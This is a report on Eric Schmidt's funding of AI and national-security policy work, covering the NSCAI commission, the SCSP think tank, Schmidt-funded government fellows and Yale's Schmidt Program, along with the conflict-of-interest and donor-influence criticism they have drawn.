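# Yale's Schmidt Program and Eric Schmidt's funding of AI and national security research

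## 2016 to 2021: Schmidt's government advisory roles and the National Security Commission on AI

Yale University founded the Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power, a teaching and research program, in December 2021 with $15.3 million from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Eric Schmidt had just finished leading a federal commission that urged the United States to spend heavily to stay ahead of China in AI, and critics suspect that this view shapes the policy research the Schmidts fund.

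Schmidt joined Google in 2001 and was its chief executive until 2011, then stayed on as executive chairman and technical adviser, according to *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair*, a biography on Congress's website. In 2017 he co-founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization. He had chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the Defense Department on technology, since 2016. Drawing on reporting by ProPublica, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) wrote in a letter to the secretary of defense that board members could talk to anyone in the department about all but its most secret programs.

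Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense authorization act that became law on August 13, 2018. The secretaries of defense and commerce and the senior members of six congressional committees appointed its 15 members. The commission was to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its "national security and defense needs", and its only formal power was to advise the president and Congress. Congress originally scheduled it to close in October 2020, but it ran until October 2021. The privacy group EPIC, which sued the commission, has published the fullest account of its legal basis.

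Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four other members worked for companies that sell computing services to the government. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs. The rest included a NASA laboratory scientist, a university president, a former telecommunications regulator and two venture investors.

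### The argument of the final report

NSCAI's commissioners approved their roughly 750-page *Final Report* on March 1, 2021. They begin the executive summary by arguing that a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. They conclude that AI will be a source of great power for the countries and companies that use it well.

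NSCAI's commissioners said that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to pass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change. They were more measured in the chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, conceding that the leading indexes still put the United States ahead and gave China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it.

The commissioners argued that a Chinese lead in AI, a largely commercial technology, would threaten American security because of who governs China. They listed what Chinese companies and researchers had achieved, from facial recognition to 5G networks, and wrote that none of it would concern them except that "China is led by a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests." Schmidt and Work added that the Chinese government already used AI for surveillance and repression, which made the rivalry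 "a values competition" too.

The military case was more concrete. NSCAI argued that human operators cannot keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles without AI of their own, and that American forces could lose their technical edge within ten years. The argument's urgency depends on a claim near the end of the summary that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages." The summary presents this as something "we know" and offers no evidence for it. If the claim is wrong and a country that falls behind can catch up easily, a few years in second place would do far less harm than the commissioners feared.

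From these premises the commissioners concluded that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI and that the government should direct money and institutions to that end, a position known here as the competition view. Schmidt had been making this case in public for some time. *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (Vanian, 2020) reported that he told an online event that more federal research money was essential because the sum "can't be made up by private philanthropy." A fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Vanian that his group also wanted more funding, $25 billion a year for AI research by 2025.

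The commission qualified this view in ways its critics sometimes overlook. It said it did not want a state-directed economy, warned that cutting all ties with Chinese science and business would hurt the United States, and proposed a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on emerging technology. The commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest, but they wanted Washington to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

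### The sums, and what became law

NSCAI's largest request was for research funding. Its action plan *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) put federal spending on non-defense AI research at about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020 and recommended that Congress double it annually until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The plan also proposed creating a National Technology Foundation, with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year, to move discoveries from the laboratory to the market. Other proposals included 30 more national AI research institutes, at $600 million over five years, and five-year awards of about $5.5 million each for leading researchers.

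Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, an account for the American Institute of Physics, reports the corresponding military target of $8 billion a year for defense AI research by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion. The two targets total $40 billion, the figure that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment" in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. Their letter gives no period for the $40 billion, but Peterson read it as an annual sum, and the matching total supports that reading.

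Schmidt and Work suggested "perhaps $35 billion" in federal investment and incentives for chips, because a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made the vast majority of the most advanced ones. The commission's stated goal was to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It also proposed a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve corps, thousands of fellowships, and easier visas and green cards for skilled immigrants. A Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president, would coordinate all this from the White House. Schmidt and Work expected the total to reach "hundreds of billions" of federal dollars in the coming years, and compared the effort to building the interstate highways.

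Congress acted on some of the commission's recommendations before the final report appeared, because the commissioners had been sending them since 2019, some with draft legislation. In NSCAI's *Preface*, they wrote that the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 had already adopted "a number of" their proposals. The same act contained the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a White House office to coordinate AI research, gave the research institutes a basis in law and created a task force on shared computing resources for academics. The spending goals were modest by the commission's standards. Peterson put them at a little more than $1 billion for the year across three agencies.

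Chips were the bigger success. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants and $13 billion for research and related programs, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024). It also provided a 25 percent tax credit, which Congress has since raised to 35 percent. It is hard to say how much of this to credit to the commission. The industry association traces the act's origins to the first Trump administration, and Peterson reported that when the commission published, supporters were already seeking money for chip programs that existed in law. *Working the Refs*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, contends that Schmidt and his proxies "played a major role" in shaping the legislation. Warren quotes Schmidt himself as saying that the commission helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

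Congress mostly declined to fund AI research at the level the commission recommended. The commission's schedule called for $16 billion in non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025, but the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The commission's influence was therefore uneven. It got about a fifth of its figure for research but close to its figure for chips, where a powerful industry and much of Congress wanted the same thing.

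### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Schmidt invested in AI companies while he chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which urged the government to buy and fund more AI. This was a potential conflict of interest because he could gain financially from the commission's advice. CNBC and the technology news site Protocol examined those investments in October 2022, and Warren based her letter on their reporting two months later.

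As evidence, Warren cited the more than $2 billion that Schmidt and his business partners had put into companies focused on AI. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for up to $950 million in contracts, a ceiling rather than the amount paid. It had also backed Duality Technologies, an encryption company that won a contract from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt chaired the commission. The Revolving Door Project's *Eric Schmidt*, a critical profile, puts that contract at $14.5 million. Warren also cited a CNBC finding that Schmidt had personally invested in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. Schmidt's stake in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which Vanian called a "huge holding" in 2020, may have been a bigger issue than these startups.

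The commission had no contracts to award, and none of this shows that Schmidt steered one to anyone. Warren argued more broadly that the commission's recommendations "could direct funds" to him and his partners. Federal law bars temporary advisers from taking part "personally and substantially" in any "particular matter" that affects their own finances. The main legal question is whether a general call for more AI spending counts as such a matter, and Warren did not claim to have settled it. She asked the Pentagon whether Schmidt had received any ethics waivers, and whether anyone had advised him to sell his stake in Beacon or step aside.

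There is some evidence that Schmidt followed the disclosure rules. Even Warren acknowledged that he had told the government about Beacon, and EPIC learned from commission records that he had filed a 38-page ethics form. But EPIC's lawyer Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides* that the government withheld the whole form when EPIC requested it. Readers of the final report, which showed that its chairman wanted far more federal money for AI, therefore could not use the form to check what he owned.

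The other reply is that Congress meant industry to take part. It told the commission to study investment, workforce and national competitiveness, and the officials who appointed Catz, Jassy and Moore knew where they worked. People who have built large AI systems know things that career officials do not. All 15 members, including those with no company affiliation, also reached consensus on the report. This is a fair answer to the complaint that executives took part at all, but it does less to explain why the commission met in private for its first year.

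The commission held dozens of meetings in its first year, all closed to the public, and received more than 100 briefings. EPIC sued over this secrecy in September 2019. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that December that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it also had to open its meetings and publish its records as it went along. The commissioners later cited their five public sessions and more than 2,500 pages of released material as proof of their commitment to transparency, but that passage did not mention that a court had ordered the openness.

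Winters reported that the released papers also include an outside presentation to the commission that framed American AI policy as direct competition with China. EPIC criticized the final report for proposing no binding limits on AI, but credited the commissioners with recommending risk assessments and stronger privacy oversight. In a December 2021 interview, after the commission had closed, Schmidt said of regulation, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens".

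That quotation comes from the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024), which makes a different charge. Tax filings show that in 2019 a Schmidt family nonprofit put nearly $17 million into a fund that channels money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. Two years later, the commission's final report cited Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" when discussing competition with China. The group also obtained emails from September 2019 in which a Schmidt Futures employee asked commission staff to suggest people Schmidt might meet in China "in a personal capacity". A research director replied that they would be "happy to help out". Schmidt Futures did not respond to the group's request for comment.

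The emails are the more serious finding, because ethics rules bar such advisers from using government staff for private purposes, though they do not show what the staff recommended. The investment is weaker evidence of a conflict than it first appears, because the money belonged to a nonprofit and a stake in Chinese AI would give its holder a reason to go easy on China. The commission instead called for tighter export controls and closer screening of foreign investment. If anything, the investment suggests Schmidt was friendlier toward China in his dealings than in his warnings. According to a Chinese summary of one meeting on that trip, he said the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy.

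### Conflict of interest and funder influence

Schmidt chaired the commission, but public money paid for it. The criticism of his later philanthropy concerns funder influence, meaning a donor's effect on other people's research. This is a separate issue from an adviser's investments in AI companies, since either can exist without the other.

A donor can influence research by choosing which questions to fund, for example by paying for studies of how the United States can outpace China but none on whether it needs to race. The donor can also select a director or a class of fellows who already share the donor's outlook and need no instructions. Finally, the donor can ask for changes to a draft or block its publication.

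Of these, interference with content is the easiest to prohibit. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, requires its donors to accept that it keeps control of the content and conclusions of its work (Brookie, Felt and colleagues, 2026, *US leadership in the age of AI*). Such a rule protects what researchers write once they have the job, but it does not govern which projects attract money or whom a donor wants to run them.

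## October 2021 onward: The Special Competitive Studies Project and Schmidt-funded staff in government

The National Security Commission on AI, through which Schmidt had advised the government, closed in October 2021. On October 5 he announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that would continue the commission's work with private money, including his own. At the time, his philanthropic organization, Schmidt Futures, was also helping to pay for experts who worked inside federal agencies.

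### From commission to think tank

Most of the commission's staff moved to SCSP. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became chief executive, and by December 2022 at least 13 former colleagues had joined him, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*. Schmidt became chair. SCSP's launch announcement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), named a bipartisan board that included Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, and Mac Thornberry, a retired Republican congressman. Thornberry, then a committee chairman, had called Schmidt when Congress was setting up the commission, according to AI Today (2025), SCSP's promotional magazine.

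The idea for the think tank came from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who wrote a book on AI with Schmidt. Kissinger had led the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956. Its experts from business, the military and universities wrote reports on foreign policy, defense, education and economic inequality. According to AI Today, Kissinger proposed reviving the model "to focus this time on AI and the threat from China". The new project therefore had a narrower subject. It also started from a conclusion that Schmidt, Work and their fellow commissioners had reached seven months earlier, that the United States must stay ahead.

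SCSP is legally part of the Schmidts' family foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. The Tech Transparency Project found no separate registration for it with the tax authorities or the state of Virginia. The foundation's tax return for 2021, *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), suggests why, since it lists SCSP among the foundation's own charitable activities and Bajraktari among its officers. Anyone who wants to know what SCSP spends has to look in the accounts of the foundation, which spent $313 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*.

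The foundation reported spending $2.0 million on SCSP in 2021, when the think tank existed for only three months. Granted AI, a database of grantmakers, gives a later figure of $13.4 million without a year. The year is probably 2022, because Intellispect's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* lists the same set of programs for that year. If so, SCSP accounted for about 7 percent of the foundation's spending in 2022, and the amount was nearly as large as the Schmidts' whole gift to Yale. Bajraktari's salary was $579,500. Schmidt was still SCSP's main funder in June 2025, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025).

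Schmidt both funds and chairs SCSP, so a rule like the Atlantic Council's, which keeps donors away from the content of research, would make little sense there. Wendy Schmidt also sits on its board of managers. SCSP is better understood as a way for Schmidt to develop and promote his views than as an independent institute that he might sway. This is not improper, and SCSP is open about who founded it. But when SCSP and Schmidt agree, they are not two independent sources.

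### Reports, advice and the AI Expo

SCSP divides its work among six panels, on subjects from foreign policy to military readiness. Its 2025 reports cover electric vehicles, the use of AI in espionage and the lessons of recent wars, and it also tracks competition between the United States and China across a range of technologies. Its staff also advise the government directly. Bajraktari joined the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which the Commerce Department manages. In July 2026, SCSP commented on a plan to rewrite the rules for federal grants. Its filing, *Response to the Office of Management and Budget's Proposed Rule* (2026), describes SCSP as building on the commission's work.

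SCSP's recommendations have changed with the industry's needs. The commission had asked mainly for research money and chip plants. By 2025 SCSP was urging the government to support very large, secure computing sites with plenty of electricity, and to digitize permitting so that builders could get approval faster. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made similar proposals. According to SCSP's *Winning the AI Race*, the plan called for new exemptions from environmental review and for wider use of PermitAI, an Energy Department project that applies AI to those reviews. In an SCSP statement, Bajraktari called the plan "a critical component for winning the techno-economic competition of the 21st century". Companies that build data centers had obvious reasons to want the same things, so SCSP's influence here is as hard to isolate as the commission's influence on the CHIPS Act.

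SCSP also takes its case to students. Ryan Carpenter, an SCSP adviser, aims to hold a workshop at a different university each month of the school year. He told AI Today that students have rarely heard anyone say "that our country needs you to win this techno-economic competition". As Carpenter describes them, the workshops start from the view that the country needs to win this competition and ask students to find their place in it, so a student could leave without hearing the case that the competition itself is a mistake. In March 2025 SCSP launched an online course with the education company Coursera for mid-level managers at national security agencies.

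The think tank's most public product is the AI+ Expo for National Competitiveness, a free annual convention in Washington that began in 2024. Goldman, who attended the second one in June 2025, found thousands of officials, officers, executives and students there, and "soft lobbying" everywhere. Lockheed Martin staged demonstrations, and OpenAI promoted a model it had just installed at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The International Committee of the Red Cross used its booth to ask whether AI makes wars better or worse, and protesters outside chanted "No tech for genocide" during Schmidt's keynote. Google, which Schmidt used to run, returned as a sponsor for the third Expo in May 2026, according to an SCSP press release (2026).

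### Schmidt's arguments in 2025

In March 2025, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper argues that whoever built it first might dominate everyone else, so a major power would sabotage a rival's project that came close, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centers. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper also opposes a crash government program to build superintelligence, partly because it would invite such an attack.

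In his Expo keynote, Schmidt illustrated the reasoning by imagining a competitor about six months behind the United States. That gap would be tolerable in most technologies, but if AI begins to improve very steeply past a certain point, the country that is behind can never catch up. Its leaders would have to consider bombing the other side's data centers before that point arrives.

The commission had used a milder form of this first-mover claim to argue for moving quickly. By 2025 Schmidt was also using it to explain why a runaway American lead could start a war. The newer argument also assumes that the country that is behind can see the critical moment coming and has some way to prevent it. If progress is gradual, or if the leading country can hide or scatter its computers, the threat of sabotage deters much less.

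Schmidt still held the competition view. In the same keynote, he described an ideal military built around networks of surveillance and bomber drones, and said he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to the American companies that hope to build them. He added that many of those companies were exhibiting at the show.

In a talk at Harvard on December 1, 2025, Schmidt put more weight on limits than he had four years earlier, when he talked about waiting for something bad to happen before regulating. He predicted that within four years AI systems would be able to improve themselves without human direction, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. He said that at some stage somebody would have to say "We just went too far", though there was no agreement on where that point lay. He wanted humans to stay in charge, but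 he proposed no specific limit and named nobody to enforce one.

At Harvard, Schmidt also worried that China was winning in open-source AI, models that anyone can download and adapt, and asked the government and nonprofits to fund American alternatives. But he observed that Chinese companies had concentrated more on putting AI into everyday products than on superintelligence. "It appears that the two are pursuing different paths," he said. If he is right, that weakens one of the main arguments for American haste, that China will build superintelligence first if the United States slows down. The narrower worry that the rest of the world will come to depend on Chinese models would remain.

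Schmidt and SCSP agree on most practical matters. Both see China as the main rival and want the government to spend more on American technology, and SCSP gave Schmidt a platform for his warning about bombed data centers. They differ in emphasis. SCSP's leaders talk about AI as a contest to win, and Bajraktari told AI Today that "if we lose here, we will lose on everything," while Schmidt now argues that coming too close to a decisive victory could itself be dangerous. In its first newsletter, quoted by the Tech Transparency Project, SCSP cautioned against "national regulation FOMO", the fear of missing out on rules that other countries are passing. That position is in some tension with Schmidt's later call for someone to decide when AI has gone too far.

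Many people whom Schmidt does not fund also hold the competition view. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a commentary on the strategy report that SCSP published in May 2024, places the report's ideas within fairly mainstream policy discussion in Washington. Goldman called Schmidt's outlook "increasingly the consensus view". This makes his influence harder to measure, because a researcher who shares his outlook may have picked it up elsewhere.

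### Schmidt-funded fellows in federal agencies

Schmidt's money also helped pay people working in government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law from the early 1970s, lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities, nonprofits and local governments while someone else pays them. For-profit companies cannot sponsor these experts, and Schmidt Futures is legally a limited liability company, though it describes itself as philanthropic. It instead gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, an established Washington nonprofit that set up a "Talent Hub" in 2021 to place fellows in agencies.

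Politico first reported on March 28, 2022, that more than a dozen employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had been associates of Schmidt, and that Schmidt's charity had indirectly paid two of them, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*. The office had about 140 staff, according to E&E News' *Meet the climate and energy wonks in Biden's embattled science office*. One of the two people the charity indirectly paid was Marc Aidinoff, who had become the office's chief of staff by the time Winters wrote about the affair that April. Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, had warned of "significant" ethical concerns because Schmidt had investments in areas that the office dealt with. She later filed a whistleblower complaint.

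The numbers grew that December, when the Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 Federation fellows across the government and Politico reported more than two dozen. The Washington Times (2022) placed all the jobs in the White House, but InfluenceWatch, a database run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists fellows at the departments of Energy, Education, Transportation and Homeland Security, the Federal Trade Commission and elsewhere. At least one, Jonathan Lipman, appears to have worked for Schmidt Futures while a fellow at the General Services Administration. The Federation removed his name from its website within days of Politico's first story.

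Schmidt paid only part of the cost of these fellows. The Federation and Schmidt Futures both said that no donor supplied more than 30 percent of the program's money, according to InfluenceWatch. Schmidt Futures' exact share is not public, but if it was close to 30 percent, it would have covered the equivalent of about seven of the 24 positions.

The White House said that neither Schmidt nor the Federation had any influence on policy and that "any suggestion otherwise is false." Schmidt Futures had already responded on the day the first story appeared, saying in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) that it was one of 20 contributors, that a neutral party administered the money, and that it had "no control over specific appointments, policies or agencies". It added that the science office had been short of funds for decades and had used pooled donations for more than 25 years. Don Wuebbles,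 who had worked in the office under President Obama, likewise told E&E News that it was "begging and borrowing" to get the expertise it needed. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, was not satisfied and asked the office for its communications with the Federation and details of the fellows' pay.

No one has disproved the claim that Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors, but the claim understates its role. The Talent Hub was part of the Federation's Day One Project, which develops policy proposals. Schmidt Futures "led" the effort to create that project, according to an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* cited by the Tech Transparency Project. The Federation's chairman, Gilman Louie, had served on Schmidt's commission. He also ran America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund for technology important to national security. The tax return of the Schmidts' foundation shows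 that it gave $3 million for the fund in 2021. The Day One Project proposed that Congress put $5 billion a year for ten years into a government technology fund with much the same design.

Even so, neither the Tech Transparency Project nor the summaries of Politico's reporting identify a decision that a fellow made for Schmidt's benefit. Much of the watchdog's case rests on overlap between fellows' assignments and Schmidt's investments. For instance, the group notes that six fellows worked on clean energy and that Schmidt had backed clean energy startups. His portfolio is so broad that almost any technical job in government would overlap with it. Most of the known placements also had little to do with China. One exception was a fellow at the immigration service who worked on AI, immigration and national security, a subject on which the commission had made recommendations.

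The best evidence of influence through personnel choices comes from a different grant. Schmidt Futures paid for a Federation project on reforming how the Defense Department sets its budget. In its annual report for 2021, the Federation said the project would deliver, among other things, "a slate of commissioner candidates" for officials to consider and another slate for the commission's staff. Officials were free to ignore the names.

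## December 2021 onward: The gift to Yale, its critics and what the program teaches

Yale accepted the Schmidts' gift in December 2021, two months after their think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), opened. Wendell Wallach, a Yale technology ethicist and critic of the gift, put it at $15.3 million in *The techno-military-industrial-academic complex* (2022), a commentary for Fortune magazine. In a press release about a different program two months after the gift, Schmidt Futures said the Schmidts had founded the Schmidt Program "to encourage the study of AI through an interdisciplinary lens", whereas SCSP would make recommendations to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness.

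The program belongs to International Security Studies, a research and teaching center that had joined Yale's Jackson Institute for Global Affairs only that October, according to CT by the Numbers' *First New School to Launch at Yale in Four Decades*. Jackson became a full school in 2022. Ted Wittenstein, the center's executive director, runs the Schmidt Program and teaches its main course. He was a Yale undergraduate during the September 11 attacks. He then worked for the commission that examined American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and for the State Department, according to The Politic's interview with him, *Global Challenges, Global Solutions*.

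In April 2018, more than three years before his gift, Schmidt gave the keynote at a Yale conference on cyberwarfare and AI, which APSIA's *Johnson Center conference addresses cyberwarfare and artificial intelligence* describes. Henry Kissinger, later his co-author, spoke after him. The panelists on AI and global security included Robert Work, later the vice chair of Schmidt's commission, and Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI. Yale's security scholars were already discussing AI before the gift, so the money did not create their interest. Schmidt may have chosen Yale because he had met people there who thought about AI much as he did.

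The closest known tie between donor and recipient was Eric Braverman. A Milken Institute biography for a 2021 event lists him as chief executive of Schmidt Futures, a senior fellow at Yale and a board member of the Jackson Institute. The head of the Schmidts' philanthropy therefore helped oversee the institute that received their gift that year. The biography does not show whether he had any part in arranging it.

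Braverman left Schmidt Futures in August 2023 to start a charity called Telescope, which the Schmidts planned to support with seed money, according to Axios' *First look* (2023). Yale's latest course catalogue still lists him as teaching a Jackson seminar, Ethical Choices in Public Leadership. It covers questions such as when a leader should admit failure or work with unsavory partners, and its description does not mention AI. He was already teaching the ethics of public leadership in 2021, so the seminar is poor evidence that the gift bought him a teaching role.

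### The Grand Strategy resignation

Yale accepted the Schmidts' gift at an awkward time. About two months earlier, The New York Times had reported on its front page that Beverly Gage, a history professor, was resigning as director of Yale's Brady-Johnson Program in Grand Strategy because of pressure from a donor. The program is a year-long course for 20 to 25 students. Nicholas Brady and Charles Johnson, both Yale alumni, endowed it in 2006 with $17.5 million, slightly more than the Schmidts later gave.

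Yale Alumni Magazine's *Grand strategy director resigns over donor involvement* gives Gage's account. In November 2020 Bryan Garsten, a political scientist who taught in the program, published an opinion piece that strongly criticized President Trump. Brady complained in an email that it was "not what Charlie Johnson and I signed up for". He began to ask how Gage's program taught its subject, and eventually invoked a clause in the 2006 gift agreement providing for a five-person "board of visitors" to advise on appointments. Yale had never set up the board but now moved to do so. When the university accepted Johnson's list of names, which included Kissinger, Gage decided to leave.

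Gage called the donors' concerns "kind of vague", a mixture of methodological, ideological and political objections. Since 2016 she had widened the course beyond great-power foreign policy to include domestic policy and social movements. Brady and Johnson declined to comment to the magazine. Yale's president, Peter Salovey, said he was "genuinely sorry" that Gage had received more unsolicited input from donors than faculty should have to accept. Later that month the Faculty of Arts and Sciences Senate voted unanimously to ask for a committee to examine Yale's existing gift agreements.

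Brady and Johnson funded a different program, and Gage's account shows that donors had interfered at Yale, not that Schmidt did. The two programs are connected through Wittenstein, who was helping to oversee both by July 2023 (Yale Center Beijing, 2023), and through Kissinger, who was Johnson's nominee and Schmidt's co-author. Neither connection is evidence of pressure from Schmidt.

How Brady and Johnson gained their influence is more relevant to the Schmidt Program. They used a right that Yale had granted them in writing but that nobody had exercised for about 14 years, until a teacher published something Brady disliked. A gift can therefore look harmless for a long time, and outsiders need to see the agreement to judge it. The terms of the Schmidt agreement do not appear to be public. It might give the donors a say in appointments, or it might rule that out, which Yale had good reason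 to do because its president had apologized shortly before.

### Wallach's argument

Wallach had been an affiliated scholar at Yale since 2001. He was already writing a critique of *The Age of AI*, the book by Schmidt, Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, when he read about the gift. As a graduate student he had taken part in the Harvard strike of 1969, which grew out of anger at the university's complicity in the Vietnam War. He saw the Yale gift as a step toward a similar alliance, this time including the technology industry.

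Wallach's premise was that Schmidt's book and the commission's report were encouraging the use of AI in weapons and "ratcheting up a new Cold War" with China. He thought China would rather dominate the world economy than fight such a war. If he was right, a university program that spread Schmidt's outlook would make a dangerous and avoidable rivalry more likely. Someone who accepts the commission's view of China would be much less worried, even if Wallach were right about everything else.

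Wallach thought the program's name revealed its outlook. He wrote that Yale could have named it for international cooperation, international security or even national security, but chose "National Power". This is suggestive but weak evidence, because "national power" is an ordinary phrase in schools of international affairs. Jackson's Blue Center for Global Strategic Assessment, a separate center that opened in 2024, also plans to study "the elements of national power", according to APSIA's *Jackson School launches Blue Center for Global Strategic Assessment*. A scholar of national power may well conclude that a race for it is foolish. The name does set the topic, though, and a program with that name will naturally study what AI does for governments before what it does for workers or patients. It is also unclear who chose the name, and if Yale's own faculty proposed it, it reveals their outlook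 more than Schmidt's.

The argument about money is stronger. Wallach observed that universities struggle to pay for the humanities while technology companies and their wealthy founders readily "fund research that serves their interests". Donors don't have to interfere to get such research, because scholars do more of the work that people will pay for.

Yale would probably reply that students wanted the program. In early 2024 Odd Arne Westad, the historian who then directed International Security Studies, told Taiwan's digital minister that the program had become "one of our key programs" and was attracting more and more students and faculty, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Conversation with Yale University delegation*. But courses, speakers and trips abroad also attract students, and those cost money. To separate demand from funding, one would need the Schmidt Program's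 budget, which does not appear to be public, and the budgets of programs that found no such donor.

Wittenstein had assured Wallach in a video call that fulfilling the grant's goal required critical perspectives. Wallach replied in print that this would ensure "a minimum of academic integrity", but that critics commonly end up "co-opted and marginalized". He added, "We'll see." As a prediction, this is nearly impossible to refute, because critics count as marginalized if they stay away and co-opted if they join. A fairer test would be whether critics have a regular place in the program and whether its people ever reach conclusions that Schmidt would dislike.

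### Courses and speakers

The program's main course has the same name as the program and lasts two terms. After an introduction to AI, students take up seven subjects, which Yale's catalogue lists as:

- lethal autonomous weapons and the nature of conflict
- disinformation and the future of democracy
- competition and conflict in US-China relations
- AI ethics and safety
- AI governance
- nanotechnology and quantum computing
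- outer-space development

Only one of the seven areas is explicitly about China, and two cover subjects that Wallach would want on any syllabus. The catalogue also includes the question of how people can build AI systems that are safe and "aligned with human values", which would suit a course on AI safety. But it describes all seven as areas where technology poses "significant security concerns", so it presents even ethics as a security problem. None of the seven is named for the power of technology companies, one of Wallach's main worries.

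Wittenstein also teaches a graduate seminar with the computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum. Jackson and Yale's computer science department offer it jointly, and it aims to prepare students to research problems that technology alone cannot solve, such as cyber espionage, ransomware and the theft of intellectual property. The catalogue does not show whether Schmidt money pays for the seminar.

A course description lists the subjects a teacher covers, but not the readings, the time spent on each subject or what the teacher argues in class. In a session on US-China competition, a teacher could present the commission's final report as settled fact or spend two hours criticizing it. The reading lists and the students' papers would be much better evidence of Schmidt's influence than the list of topics.

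The clearest sign that Wittenstein kept his word to Wallach is a weekly Digital Ethics Workshop. In an undated interview from when GPT-4 was new, Wittenstein told The Politic that the program developed the workshop with Luciano Floridi, the founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center. Because Floridi runs his own center, he should be harder to sideline than an occasional guest. The workshop's existence doesn't show that it has criticized the commission's view of competition, since it could spend a year on bias and privacy without discussing that view.

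The program's outer space series is much closer to the commission's way of thinking. It accompanies a course that Wittenstein taught with Colonel Lester Oberg of Yale's Air Force officer training unit. In February 2025 the series hosted General Jay Raymond, the first head of the US Space Force, and Coen reported his talk in *Space Is The Great Equalizer*. Raymond called China the greatest threat to the United States in space and said he worried most about how fast it was advancing. He wanted a larger share of the federal budget for the Space Force and closer partnership with commercial space companies. The commission had made much the same case about AI, citing the speed of China's progress and the need for public money and private partners. Still, a retired Space Force chief would probably say this to any audience, and one speaker cannot represent a whole series.

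In January 2025 Wittenstein's class toured AI and technology companies in San Francisco and Silicon Valley. Yale SF, an alumni group, promised "probing discussions" about what AI means for statecraft in its invitation to a reception during the trip (*Tech & Global Affairs*, 2024). The visit let future officials question the people who build the technology, while the companies could make their case to them. A tour like this would do little to reassure Wallach, who complained in 2022 that companies and wealthy donors were shaping the story the public hears about AI.

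### Talks with Chinese students

The program's exchanges with China are harder to reconcile with his account. In April 2023 Wittenstein co-chaired two rounds of talks on AI with Renmin University in Beijing. Six students from each side gave presentations, and the faculty who commented included a Yale historian, a physicist and a roboticist. The discussions covered risk management and ways to build trust between the two countries, according to Renmin University of China (2023). One Chinese participant recalled that students had suggested areas for cooperation, including autonomous weapons and the use of AI in strategic decisions. Renmin had good reason to stress harmony in its press release, but Westad gave a similar account to the Taiwanese minister a year later. His group had just come from Beijing, where he said it had held a "very open discussion" with students, mainly from Renmin.

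These talks are good evidence that the program does not simply teach students to see China as an enemy. They are weaker evidence of independence from Schmidt, because his commission wanted the United States to outcompete China but also recommended regular dialogue with Beijing.

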